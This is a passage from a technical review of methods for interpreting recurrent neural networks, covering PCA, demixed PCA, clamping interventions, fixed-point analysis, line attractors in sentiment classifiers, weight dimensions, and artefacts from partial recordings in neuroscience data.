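| Brain–computer interface, three datasets | 0.17–0.23 | 0.03–0.06 in the two largest |

With a brain–computer interface, the monkey controls a cursor with its recorded neural activity, and the experimenters choose the readout weights. They usually choose weights that lie within the leading components, so these datasets unsurprisingly look the most aligned. For the other recordings, the true readout is unknown, so the researchers estimated it by regression.

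The evidence for an ordering is reasonable, but the evidence for two separate regimes is weak. In the simulated cycling networks, the ratio was 1.6 (8/5) in the oblique case and 0.5 (2/4) in the aligned case. By these values, the reaching data would count as aligned, and even the cycling data fall between the two. However, the ratios are not fully comparable, because the cycling recordings are averages over trials and the others are single trials. Noise in single trials increases the number of components needed for the activity, which lowers the ratio. The number of recorded neurons also matters, because $\rho$ for a random readout is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. When Schuessler and colleagues reduced the number of neurons, $\rho$ in the cycling and reaching data changed almost as it would for an oblique network, and $\rho$ in the interface data changed at a rate between the two regimes.

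*eLife* published the study by Schuessler and colleagues, and its editors called the evidence that both types exist in the brain "convincing". The researchers were more careful and wrote that they did not see regimes as different as those in the simulations.

### Choosing how many components to keep

If the output curve rises at least as fast as the variance curve, the leading components are a good place to start. They are few, they are large enough to measure reliably, and plotting them shows the activity that the network turns into its output. But the plot can look like a more complete explanation than it is. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a network trained to remember locations on a track. The first two components of the network's activity form a loop that maps onto the track, but the researchers caution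 that this is only a correlation, and that such components may not be sufficient to explain the computation.

If the output curve lags behind, the simplest remedy is to include more components until the curve levels off. Plotting the individual $q_k$ also helps, because it can show that, for example, only three of the first eight components matter to the output. The leading components should stay in the analysis even if their shares are zero, because they may sustain the activity.

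Eight components are much harder to picture than two, and extending the range also makes the analysis more sensitive to noise. The components that matter are now small, and a large readout magnifies errors in them. Schuessler and colleagues therefore switched off the noise when they computed their output curves, and got similar results by averaging over trials. If the researcher estimates the readout by regression, every added component improves the fit to the data used for fitting, even if it carries no output. The researcher should therefore compute the curve from trials that the regression has not used.

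A plot can include the output without including all the small components. Schuessler and colleagues drew the first two components together with the part of the readout direction that lies outside their plane:

$$\mathbf{w}_\perp = \mathbf{w} - (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_1)\mathbf{v}_1 - (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_2)\mathbf{v}_2.$$

This needs only one extra axis. It shows how the output relates to the largest motion, but it combines all the smaller components into one and so hides how they interact.

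Someone who only wants a network that solves the task in an interpretable way can also train a new one, starting with small readout weights. This is sensible when designing a model, but studying the new network can't explain how an existing oblique one works. Choosing small weights in advance also narrows the range of solutions the researcher will consider.

### Looking for task variables directly

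Supervised methods use the task variables to choose directions, so they can find variables that account for little variance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that PCA did worse than most other methods on benchmarks for detecting concepts in a network's activity and for steering its behaviour, and that it generally underperforms simple supervised methods.

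Targeted dimensionality reduction, which Mante and colleagues introduced for their motion and colour experiment, starts by regressing each unit's activity at each moment, across trials, on the task variables. Each variable then has one coefficient per unit, and that list of coefficients is a direction in state space. The choice of variables matters because each coefficient reflects only the variation in activity that the other variables do not explain. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* focused on two variables, choice preference and the probability that a reversal had occurred, but also included five others in its regressions, such as movement direction and reward.

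The method's main drawback is that it captures only part of the population activity. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, applied it to 832 prefrontal neurons recorded while monkeys compared two vibrations. It gave one component for the stimulus and one for the decision, which together explained 22% of the variance, while the first six principal components explained 69%. Comparing two components with six is a little unfair, and low variance doesn't matter if the aim is to explain an output that depends on low-variance components. But a single direction per variable can't show a representation that changes direction during a trial, as the stimulus representation did in these recordings. Each of the two components also still contained some activity related to the other variable.

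Demixed PCA, the alternative that Kobak and colleagues propose, tries to separate the variables without losing so much of the activity. It first splits the activity by averaging. One part follows the same time course in all conditions, one depends on the stimulus, one on the decision, and one on the combination of the two. What remains is noise. For each part $X_\phi$, with one row per unit, the method minimises

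$$\lVert X_\phi - F_\phi D_\phi X\rVert^2.$$

The matrix $D_\phi$ compresses the full activity into a few components, and $F_\phi$ expands them again to match the chosen part, $X_\phi$. Ordinary PCA is the case where the target is all of $X$ and $F$ is the transpose of $D$. Letting $F$ differ from the transpose of $D$ allows the method to read out a variable along one direction and reconstruct its activity along another. The solution can be found without a search by regressing $X_\phi$ on $X$ and then running PCA on the fitted values.

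On the vibration data, demixed PCA captured almost as much variance as PCA and separated stimulus from decision almost completely. Across four datasets, the time course common to all conditions made up 65–90% of the repeatable variance, which helps explain why the leading components of ordinary PCA often carry little information about either variable. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex* on 626 neurons from mice that tasted mixtures of sugar and salt and then licked left or right. The stimulus component varied gradually with the mixture regardless of the mouse's choice, while the choice component separated left from right choices regardless of the mixture.

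That separation was possible because the mice made mistakes. Demixed PCA requires discrete variables and data for every combination of their values, and correct trials don't supply every combination because the stimulus determines the choice. A well-trained artificial network may make almost no errors, so the researcher may have to add noise or use ambiguous stimuli to produce the missing combinations. Kobak and colleagues also found that they needed around 100 neurons or more. The number of interaction terms grows exponentially with the number of variables.

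Demixed PCA can't always separate the effects of different variables. In the switching example, with the stimulus and the task as the variables, it would recover the stimulus perfectly along $r_1 + r_2$. But the effect of the task and its interaction with the stimulus both lie along $r_1 - r_2$, so no linear method can separate them. Demixed PCA also still minimises squared error within each part, so a small stimulus-related component that the output depends on can rank behind a large one that doesn't affect the output.

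A more serious weakness of regression and decoding is that they can find a direction that carries information about a variable even if the network doesn't use that direction. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, trained a 50-unit recurrent network to judge either motion or colour, depending on context. A linear decoder found a strong motion signal even when motion was irrelevant, but stimulating the network along the decoder's direction hardly changed its choices.

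Their alternative is to fit a small network to the large one. Eight nodes stand for the two contexts, the four stimulus values and the two choices. Connections between the nodes generate the low-dimensional activity, which has to match both the units and the output:

$$\mathbf{y} = Q\mathbf{h}, \qquad \frac{d\mathbf{h}}{dt} = -\mathbf{h} + \max(0,\; A\mathbf{h} + C\mathbf{u}),$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ is the activity of the 50 units, $\mathbf{h}$ is the activity of the eight nodes, and $A$ and $C$ hold the small network's internal and input weights. The fitted circuit explained 96% of the variance in held-out activity. In it, each context node inhibited the stimulus nodes that were irrelevant in that context. Along the circuit's motion direction the signal shrank when motion was irrelevant, and stimulating the large network along this direction did shift its choices.

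Langdon and Engel then fitted the model to the monkey recordings of Mante and colleagues and again found that irrelevant signals were suppressed, contrary to the earlier regression analysis. When they removed the connections between the nodes, the suppression largely disappeared. Whether irrelevant signals appear suppressed in the monkeys therefore depends on what the method assumes about how the variables interact, and the recordings alone don't show which conclusion is correct. The circuit's directions accounted for only 11% and 7% of the variance in the two animals. The method also requires the researcher to decide in advance which variables the nodes stand for, and to repeat the fit from many random starts. In an artificial network, at least, the researcher can test competing directions by pushing or clamping the activity along each one.

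## Testing the components by intervention and explaining how the state moves

The output curve shows which components the readout uses, but not which ones keep the activity going. Consider a network whose state has two components that obey

$$\frac{dc_1}{dt} = -\omega c_2, \qquad \frac{dc_2}{dt} = \omega c_1, \qquad z = c_1.$$

Starting from (1, 0), the first component traces a cosine and the second a sine. The output is the cosine, so the first component has an output share of 100% and the second has a share of zero. Yet if a researcher holds the second component at zero, both the first component and the output stop changing.

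Conversely, a component can account for the whole output without helping to sustain the wave. This happens if we add a third component that follows the first, $dc_3/dt = -c_3 + c_1$, and let the readout use only $c_3$. Holding $c_3$ at zero for a while silences the output, but the same wave soon returns after the release. Holding $c_1$ at zero for a while also freezes $c_2$, and after the release the wave has different timing and usually a smaller amplitude.

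### How a clamp works

To clamp component $j$ at a value $a$, the researcher computes its current value, $c_j = \mathbf{v}_j \cdot (\mathbf{r} - \bar{\mathbf{r}})$, and replaces the network's activity with

$$\mathbf{r}' = \mathbf{r} + (a - c_j)\,\mathbf{v}_j.$$

The loading vectors are orthogonal, so the replacement leaves the other components unchanged at that step. The network then computes its next step from $\mathbf{r}'$, and the researcher repeats the replacement at every step. A clamp makes the network run on the altered activity, unlike Sussillo and Abbott's reconstruction from eight components.

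Fully clamping a component changes both the activity the readout receives and the activity the units send one another. Clamping only one of these at a time separates their effects. If the output fails when only the readout receives the clamped activity, the component carries the output. If the output fails when only the recurrent connections receive the clamped activity, the component helps to generate the state's motion.

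### Stopping at an unmarked place

In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan used full clamps on a network that controls a simulated agent. The agent moves along a track 200 units long and earns a reward by stopping between positions 95 and 105. At each step it chooses to stop or go, and each "go" moves it forward at a randomly drawn speed. A cue signals the reward zone on half the trials, and on the rest the agent has to work out its location by adding up its speed over time.

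The main network has 512 rectified linear units, trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to the agent's rewards. Four further layers turn the units' activity into a choice. Because this processing is nonlinear, there is no single readout vector from which to calculate the output shares described in the previous section. Clamping still works because it only requires observing what the agent does.

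The researchers first kept the leading components and clamped all the others at zero, which is each component's average value. How many components the network needed depended on what they measured:

| Goal | Components needed |
|---|---|
| Track location, with impaired stopping | 4 |
| Earn over 99% of rewards at familiar speeds | 15 |
| Earn over 99% of rewards at unfamiliar speeds | more than 35 |

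The researchers then clamped components one at a time. The first, second and fourth were necessary for both performing the task and decoding the agent's location. The third, which encodes speed, appeared to matter only when the speeds differed from those in training, so tests at the training speeds alone would have made it look unnecessary.

The sixth component accounts for 4.1% of the variance, but clamping it cut performance on uncued trials by 93%. The agent's location remained almost as easy to decode as before, so the network still had a usable estimate of it but could no longer act on that estimate properly. The experiment doesn't show what the sixth component contributes.

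Clamping could also steer the agent. The first two components form a loop that maps onto the track. When Hawes and Nolan held them at values for a place far from the reward zone, the agent never stopped. When they used values for a place at or just before the zone, it stopped all along the track. The cue made the agent stop only when the clamped location was close to the zone. This is better evidence than a loss of performance, because many kinds of damage can make an agent fail, but few would make it behave as if it were at a particular place.

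The loading vectors were much less useful for finding influential units. To measure influence, the researchers silenced each unit's signals to the other units, left its connections to the output layers intact, and recorded how far the most likely stopping place moved. Units with similar loadings often had very different effects. Changing the activity of fewer than 2% of the units, chosen by this measure, predictably shifted where the agent stopped. Choosing units by their loadings required larger groups. The comparison somewhat favours the influence measure, since effect on stopping was used both to choose the units and to test them. A large loading shows only that a unit takes part in a pattern, while the effect of its activity on the network depends on its outgoing connections.

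### When a clamp creates an abnormal state

Like a lesion, a clamp can put a network in a state it never reaches on its own. Hawes and Nolan checked for this after clamping the sixth component. The state stayed on its usual path, and single units stayed within their usual range of activity. For comparison, they multiplied all the recurrent weights by 1.1, which reduced the reward to 12.8% and drove the activity far from its usual path.

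The check rules out a gross disturbance of that kind, but not an unusual combination of ordinary values, which can be hard to see in a plot of the leading components. A closer control would displace the state by the same distance in another direction of similar variance. If that did much less damage, there would be stronger evidence that the sixth component has a specific role.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention on language models moved activity away from its natural distribution. They argue that the shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later computations. For a shift $\mathbf{v}$ in a recurrent network, that means $W\mathbf{v} = 0$ and $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v} = 0$, so the shift reaches neither the other units nor the readout.

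Other shifts activate pathways that are inactive in normal operation. Suppose the oscillating network above also contains a unit with activity $\max(0,\, c_1 + c_2 - 1.5)$. On the normal circular path, $c_1 + c_2$ never exceeds about 1.41, so this unit is always inactive. Setting both components to 1 activates it, but its effect on the output is not part of how the network normally works. According to Grant and colleagues, such a pathway can even produce the behaviour the researcher predicted, which would seem to confirm a false explanation.

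It therefore helps to clamp components at values that occur together, as in the steering experiment, where the first two components were set to a pair of values from the normal loop. But even then, the remaining components kept responding to the agent's movement while its apparent location stayed fixed. A useful second test is to replay a component's time course from another trial, which keeps both its values and its changes over time realistic.

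### Finding where the state stands still

Clamping shows which components the network depends on, but not how it gets from one state to the next. The network equation gives the rule for this motion, but with hundreds of units it is too complicated to interpret directly. Sussillo and Barak simplify it by looking for states where the motion stops and describing the motion near them.

Write the equation as $d\mathbf{x}/dt = F(\mathbf{x})$, with the input held constant. The first step is to find states that minimise

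$$q(\mathbf{x}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(\mathbf{x})\rVert^2,$$

which is half the squared speed of the state. It is zero exactly at a fixed point. The search starts many times, from states that the network visited while doing its task, so that it finds the fixed points most likely to matter. Simply running the network would find only the stable ones. It would miss saddles, which attract the state from most directions and repel it along one or a few.

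The second step is to approximate the motion near each fixed point $\mathbf{x}^*$. For a small displacement $\delta\mathbf{x}$,

$$\frac{d(\delta\mathbf{x})}{dt} \approx J\,\delta\mathbf{x}, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

The Jacobian $J$ describes how a small change in each unit affects every unit's rate of change. For a tanh network with $\tau = 1$, its entries are $W_{ij}(1 - r_j^2)$, with 1 subtracted on the diagonal for the decay.

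The third step is to compute the eigenvalues of $J$. A displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ changes in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$. It shrinks if $\lambda$ is negative, grows if $\lambda$ is positive and persists if $\lambda$ is near zero. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and produce rotation at a frequency given by the imaginary part.

A two-dimensional system from Sussillo and Barak is small enough to work through by hand:

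$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \frac{x_1}{2} - x_2.$$

Both rates are zero at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). The Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -2x_1x_2 & 1 - x_1^2 \\ \tfrac12 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At (1, ½) and (−1, −½), both eigenvalues are −1, so these points are stable. At the origin, the eigenvalues are 0.37 and −1.37, so it is a saddle. A state near the origin approaches it along one direction and leaves along the other. Which stable point it reaches depends on which side of the approach direction it started.

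The last step is to plot the fixed points, their unstable directions and some ordinary trajectories together on the principal components. PCA provides only the axes. The fixed-point search and the Jacobian use every unit, so a poor choice of components can hide part of the mechanism but can't change the eigenvalues.

### Memories, waves and slow points

Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a 1,000-unit network that stores three independent bits. A brief pulse of +1 or −1 on one of three inputs sets the corresponding output, which must keep that value until another pulse changes it. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The remaining two each had four unstable directions and served no obvious use.

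To test whether the saddles matter, the researchers gradually increased the size of a pulse that flips one bit. Weak pulses left the memory unchanged. As the pulses grew, the state passed closer to a saddle, until it crossed over and settled in the new memory. The pulse moved the state mostly in directions outside the first three components, so they had to plot this transition along the input direction instead.

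In another of their networks, a constant input selects one of 51 frequencies for a sine wave. Each input gives the network a different fixed point, which lies in the middle of the oscillation and has two unstable directions. The imaginary part of the eigenvalues for those directions closely matches the desired frequency, even though the state circles far from the point. These fixed points exist only while the input is present, so a search without it would have missed them.

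The same is true of the reward-seeking agent. Hawes and Nolan found that while the agent moves, its network has a stable fixed point ahead of the current position, which draws the state forward along the loop. When the agent stops on the track before being rewarded, the network has a line of approximately fixed points that preserves its location. One network that never received a speed of zero in training had no such line, and lost track of its location when the researchers set the speed to zero.

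Exact fixed points aren't always necessary. A memory that drifts noticeably only after 1,000 seconds is good enough for a trial that lasts 30. Linearising at a slow point, where the state barely moves, is reasonable if the change due to $J\,\delta\mathbf{x}$ is larger than both the leftover motion $F(\mathbf{x}^*)$ and the error from ignoring curvature. Sussillo and Barak found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points in a network that averages the last two pulses it received, a task that requires storing two numbers. Only two points on the sheet were exactly fixed. A series of linear systems, each taken from the nearest slow point, reproduced the network's updates well, with mean squared errors of 0.074 for shifting the older value and 0.0067 for storing the new one.

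### Counting good and bad words

In the best-known application to language, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. In their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the first two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variance in the network's activity. An untrained network's activity on the same reviews was much higher-dimensional, which suggests that training produced the low-dimensional structure.

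In a plot of the first two components, the state started near the centre and moved toward one end for positive reviews and the other for negative ones. Words such as "amazing" and "horrible" pushed it in opposite directions, while neutral words hardly moved it. This would happen if the network had a line attractor, a line of fixed points where the state can rest at any point. The state's position on the line would then store the running total of evidence.

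The researchers tested this with a fixed-point search. It found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve, and the main direction of the curve lined up with the readout weights. These networks update in discrete steps, one per word or punctuation mark, so an effect persists if the size of its eigenvalue is near 1 rather than if the eigenvalue is near zero. The time constant, in steps, is

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|.$$

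The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 steps, and the next two had time constants of about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end of the review the slowest direction would still retain 84% of the first word's effect, while the next two would each retain only 17%.

Linearising also shows how each word enters the memory. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the input for a word and $J^{\text{inp}}$ describes the immediate effect of inputs on the state, the lasting effect is approximately

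$$\mathbf{r}_1\,(\boldsymbol{\ell}_1 \cdot J^{\text{inp}}\mathbf{x}).$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\ell}_1$ and $\mathbf{r}_1$ are the left and right eigenvectors for the slowest direction. The left eigenvector determines how much of a word's effect the network retains, and the right one determines the direction in which that effect moves the state. In the trained networks, the bracketed number was positive for one kind of word, negative for the other and near zero for neutral words, and $\mathbf{r}_1$ pointed along the line of fixed points. Together with the readout's alignment, these results explain every step from a word to its effect on the answer, which PCA alone could not do.

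The mechanism amounts to counting positive and negative words. It probably accounts for most of the networks' success, because a simple classifier that ignores word order scored 93.4% on Yelp, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM, and did slightly better than the LSTM on IMDB film reviews. But counting can't explain how a network handles "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied this problem with an artificial task, where "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the meaning of the next four. The network again had a line attractor. Activity along other directions faded quickly and accounted for these temporary effects.

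The linear description also holds only locally. Its error over a single step was around 10%, but these errors accumulate, so the linearised network classified much worse when run through a whole review. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. Linear systems can therefore do the task quite well, and the poor result came from approximating the trained network.

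Nearly the same mechanism appeared across the four architectures and three datasets, although a plain recurrent network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. With more than two categories, the line becomes a higher-dimensional shape. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), a network that sorts text into $N$ categories generally stores the evidence in $N - 1$ dimensions, for example in a triangle when there are three categories.

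### Is the line really an attractor?

A fixed-point search requires a subjective threshold for how slowly the state must move for a point to count. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* and add that a linear approximation can't describe a region with several separate fixed points. They instead fit a curved surface that passes through a fixed point and attracts nearby states, along with an equation for motion on that surface.

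Marraffa and colleagues revisited the task in which a network judges one of two stimuli depending on context. Mante and colleagues had explained their network's behaviour by a line attractor, a line of resting states along which the relevant input pushes the state. Marraffa and colleagues found that they could reproduce the decisions of a 100-unit network by modelling its state as moving along a single curve, with the motion given by a fifth-order polynomial. Without a stimulus, the supposed line of resting states was a curve along which the state moved slowly toward one stable fixed point. With a stimulus, the curve had a stable point for each choice and an unstable point between them.

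In their account, the input moves the unstable point so that the starting state falls on the correct side, rather than simply pushing the state toward the right answer. For one weak stimulus, the input's direct push along the curve pointed toward the wrong choice, yet the network chose correctly. Both accounts describe slow motion along one dimension, and they may be hard to tell apart from a plot of the trajectories. But after the stimulus ends, a true line attractor would hold the accumulated evidence indefinitely, whereas on the curve the state would slowly drift.

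### From motion to connections

The next question is which connections produce the motion. The singular value decomposition can split the weight matrix as well as the table of activity:

$$W = \sigma_1\mathbf{a}_1\mathbf{b}_1^T + \sigma_2\mathbf{a}_2\mathbf{b}_2^T + \dots + \sigma_N\mathbf{a}_N\mathbf{b}_N^T.$$

Each term is one weight dimension. It measures the activity along $\mathbf{b}_i$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_i$ and pushes the units along $\mathbf{a}_i$. Weight dimensions differ from the principal components of activity, which are directions in which the state moves. A weight dimension describes a set of connections that may or may not contribute to that motion. One with $\sigma_i = 5$ has no effect if the activity along $\mathbf{b}_i$ is always zero, while one with $\sigma_i = 0.5$ contributes a push of 2 if the activity along $\mathbf{b}_i$ is 4.

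Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, compared the number of dimensions that hold most of a network's activity with the number its weight matrix needs to perform the task. They trained networks of 100 units on the context task and on producing sine waves. More than 95% of the activity variance lay in fewer than ten dimensions, even before training. But when they rebuilt the weight matrix from its largest dimensions, one example network needed 88 of them for the context task and another needed 86 for the sine waves. They used a fairly lenient standard, accepting a rebuilt network if its error was no more than four times the original's.

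Adding dimensions didn't steadily improve performance, either. In one network, 60 dimensions were enough for certain trials, but adding the 61st made trials that should have ended in one choice end in the other. The extra dimension changed the state's motion only slightly, near the start of the trial, but the state never returned to the correct path.

The researchers therefore ranked weight dimensions by their effect on the motion at states that the network visits. Removing a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1 from the output side of the weights gives $\hat W = W - \mathbf{d}\mathbf{d}^TW$. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, this changes the next state by

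$$\frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\mathbf{d}^TW\mathbf{r}\rVert = \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\,|\mathbf{d}\cdot W\mathbf{r}|.$$

They looked for the direction with the largest effect at each of more than 100 states and combined the results into one ranking. The context networks needed only 15 of these "operative dimensions", and the sine-wave networks needed 29. When directions were ranked on the input side of the weights instead, the networks needed 27 and 41, respectively.

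The equation helps explain the improvement. The effect is largest when $\mathbf{d}$ points along $W\mathbf{r}$, the total input that the units receive from one another. On the output side, combining these directions is therefore equivalent to an uncentred PCA of the recurrent input. If the activity occupies few dimensions, so does this input, and a few directions are enough to preserve it. Ranking by weight size required 88 dimensions only because it included many connections that the activity hardly used.

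The method's results also depend on which states are sampled. When Krause and colleagues used random states instead of states along the network's trajectories, the dimensions they found worked much less well. Dimensions found for one context also worked poorly for the other, though those found for one choice worked fairly well for the other choice. A small set of connections can therefore be enough for the conditions tested but not for everything the network can do.

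Hawes and Nolan rebuilt the reward-seeking agent's weights from their largest dimensions. Five dimensions were enough for over 75% of rewards at familiar speeds, but exceeding 99% required at least 224. At half the usual speed, even 128 dimensions earned no rewards on uncued trials. When activity was clamped instead, 15 components were enough for over 99% of rewards. The two results are compatible because clamping restricts the states but leaves every connection in place, whereas rebuilding the weights removes connections without restricting the states.

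The smaller weight dimensions corrected errors. When the researchers changed the agent's speed for one step, its internal estimate of location became slightly wrong. The full network corrected the estimate on the next step, but a network with only the two largest weight dimensions did not. Removing the smaller dimensions' input to either of the two largest also left the agent with no rewards on uncued trials.

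The agent may still need fewer than 224 dimensions, since that figure comes from ranking them by weight size, which performed badly in the other study. Choosing dimensions by their effect on the motion might lower the number. But that analysis would have to include states from unfamiliar speeds and from the moments after an error, or the ranking could discard the connections that make the corrections.

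### Small activity that grows

Negative eigenvalues guarantee that a small disturbance eventually fades, but not that it starts fading at once. Suppose

$$\frac{dc_1}{dt} = -c_1 + 10c_2, \qquad \frac{dc_2}{dt} = -c_2.$$

Both eigenvalues are −1. If $c_1$ starts at 1 and $c_2$ at zero, the disturbance decays. If $c_2$ starts at 1 and $c_1$ at zero, then $c_1 = 10te^{-t}$, which rises to 3.7 before it decays. This is called transient amplification, and it can occur when a matrix is non-normal, meaning that its eigenvectors aren't all at right angles. In a network with two stable states, such a rise could push the state past the boundary between them and change the outcome permanently.

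In *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens in mice. The mice heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds, and then licked left or right. The researchers fitted recurrent networks to the average activity of 7,884 neurons in a part of motor cortex that tracks the upcoming choice. Three of the model's directions represented the tone, the choice and the response. Seven others, which the researchers call residual dimensions, accounted for much of the remaining activity.

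Pushing the model's state along the choice direction early in the delay usually had only a temporary effect. Pushing it along certain residual dimensions reversed the choice, although each accounted for only 1–4% of the variance. The network's connections amplified these small pushes and carried them into the choice direction. By the end of the delay, the state had settled near one of two stable fixed points, and pushes along the choice direction had a larger effect.

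The researchers saw the same difference when they disturbed individual model neurons. Silencing or exciting 20 to 30 of the neurons most aligned with an influential residual dimension could flip the choice. The neurons most aligned with the choice direction were more active and much more strongly tuned to the choice, but disturbing them reduced the difference between left and right only temporarily, so ranking neurons by tuning would have selected the less effective targets.

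Pushes in random directions outside all ten dimensions had no effect, but that control is weaker than it looks because the model's connections are built from those ten directions alone, so it barely responds to other directions. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues report more persuasive support from experiments in mice, where stimulating small groups of neurons gave similar results. The model's reversals remain predictions about the cortex until someone perturbs the corresponding activity directly.

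Artificial networks can combine stability with amplification too. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) analyses the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that takes repeated steps while classifying an image. At every fixed point, all the eigenvalues had a magnitude below 1, so disturbances eventually faded, though a single step could enlarge some of them. The fixed point also moved from step to step, and the state followed one step behind, on average 5.9 units from the previous fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. An untrained version was also stable, so the stability came from the architecture rather than learning.

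### When most of the circuit is out of sight

A network fitted to recordings can reproduce them accurately and still have the wrong mechanism. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with two artificial circuits that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, which stores the total in a pattern of activity that excites itself. The other passed activity along a chain of patterns, none of which excited itself. A chain of 100 units with time constants of 10 milliseconds can hold a signal for about a second, although all the eigenvalues of its connection matrix are zero.

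The researchers recorded 5% of the units in each circuit and fitted a standard model with five hidden variables to each recording. Both fits were excellent, and both models had a line attractor. A common score for line attractors is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two longest time constants, and a score above 1 counts as evidence of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the longest time constant was more than 64 times the next. The line attractor in the chain's model was entirely an artefact, because a model with five variables can't pass a signal through a long chain and can produce a long memory only through a direction along which activity hardly decays.

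The error arises in networks with non-normal connections, the kind that produce transient amplification. Qian and colleagues showed that in linear networks with symmetric connections, partial recordings don't create false line attractors, and a real one can be recovered. In nonlinear networks, partial recordings can also create false fixed points and oscillations.

The bias that Qian and colleagues describe makes the mouse model's two stable states less certain than its good fit suggests, because the recordings cover only part of the circuit. Some independent evidence for these states comes from trials when the signal to lick came at 1.8 seconds instead of 1.2. On those trials, the recorded activity along the choice direction had already levelled off by 1.2 seconds. The amplification is less likely to be an artefact, since the bias usually replaces such mechanisms with attractors.

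In an artificial network, the researcher can avoid the problem of unrecorded neurons by computing the Jacobian from the actual weights. The problem returns if they fit a simple model to a few leading components, because the model omits the other components just as it would omit unrecorded neurons. An intervention can check the result. If the network has a line attractor, a push along the line should shift the stored value for as long as the memory lasts. In a chain, the effect of a push should disappear once the signal reaches the end, and sooner if the push is applied at a later stage of the chain.
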